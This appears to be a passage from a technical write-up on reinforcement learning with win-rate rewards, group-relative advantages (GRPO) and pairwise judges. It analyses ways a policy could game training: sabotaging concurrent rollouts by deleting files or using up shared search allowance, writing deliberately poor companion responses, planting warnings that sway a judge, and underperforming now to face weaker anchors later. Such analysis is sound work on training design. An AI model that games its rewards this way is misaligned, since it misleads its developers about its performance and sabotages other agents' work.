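The first effect, g, is the gain from writing better responses while the comparison responses stay the same. The second is the change from altering the comparison responses. The two always cancel because the average win rate has to stay at one half. Training on win rates follows only the first effect. Even an algorithm that included both would gain nothing by weakening the comparison responses, because the same policy writes y and y′, so any gain for y would be an equal loss for y′.

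The argument fails if one rollout can affect another. If a policy writes four responses in a single output, and the reward depends on how far the best one exceeds the other three, the policy could get a higher reward by writing one decent response and three poor ones. Agents that work at the same time in a shared environment could delete one another's files or use up a shared search allowance. If an agent lowered the scores of the others in its group this way, its own advantage would rise, and training would reinforce the behaviour. This could happen even with pointwise scores, because GRPO subtracts the group mean.

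A pairwise or listwise judge creates a related incentive even when the rollouts are independent. Because the judge reads all the responses together, one response can make the others look worse. For example, it might include a warning that any answer without a worked example is unreliable. The policy can learn to do this without seeing the other responses, since they come from the same policy and tend to have predictable features. If such warnings sway the judge, responses that contain them win comparisons, and training makes the warnings more common. A judge that read each response in a separate call could still overrate the response that contained the warning, but the warning couldn't lower the scores of the others.

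If a method stores a policy's earlier responses as anchors, a policy that wrote poor responses now might be compared with weaker anchors later. GRPO wouldn't teach this strategy, because it rewards each rollout only for its result in the current step, where a deliberately poor response would score below the other responses to the same prompt. The strategy could work only if the algorithm also gave a rollout credit for rewards in later steps, or if the policy could plan across training steps and accept a lower reward in the current one.
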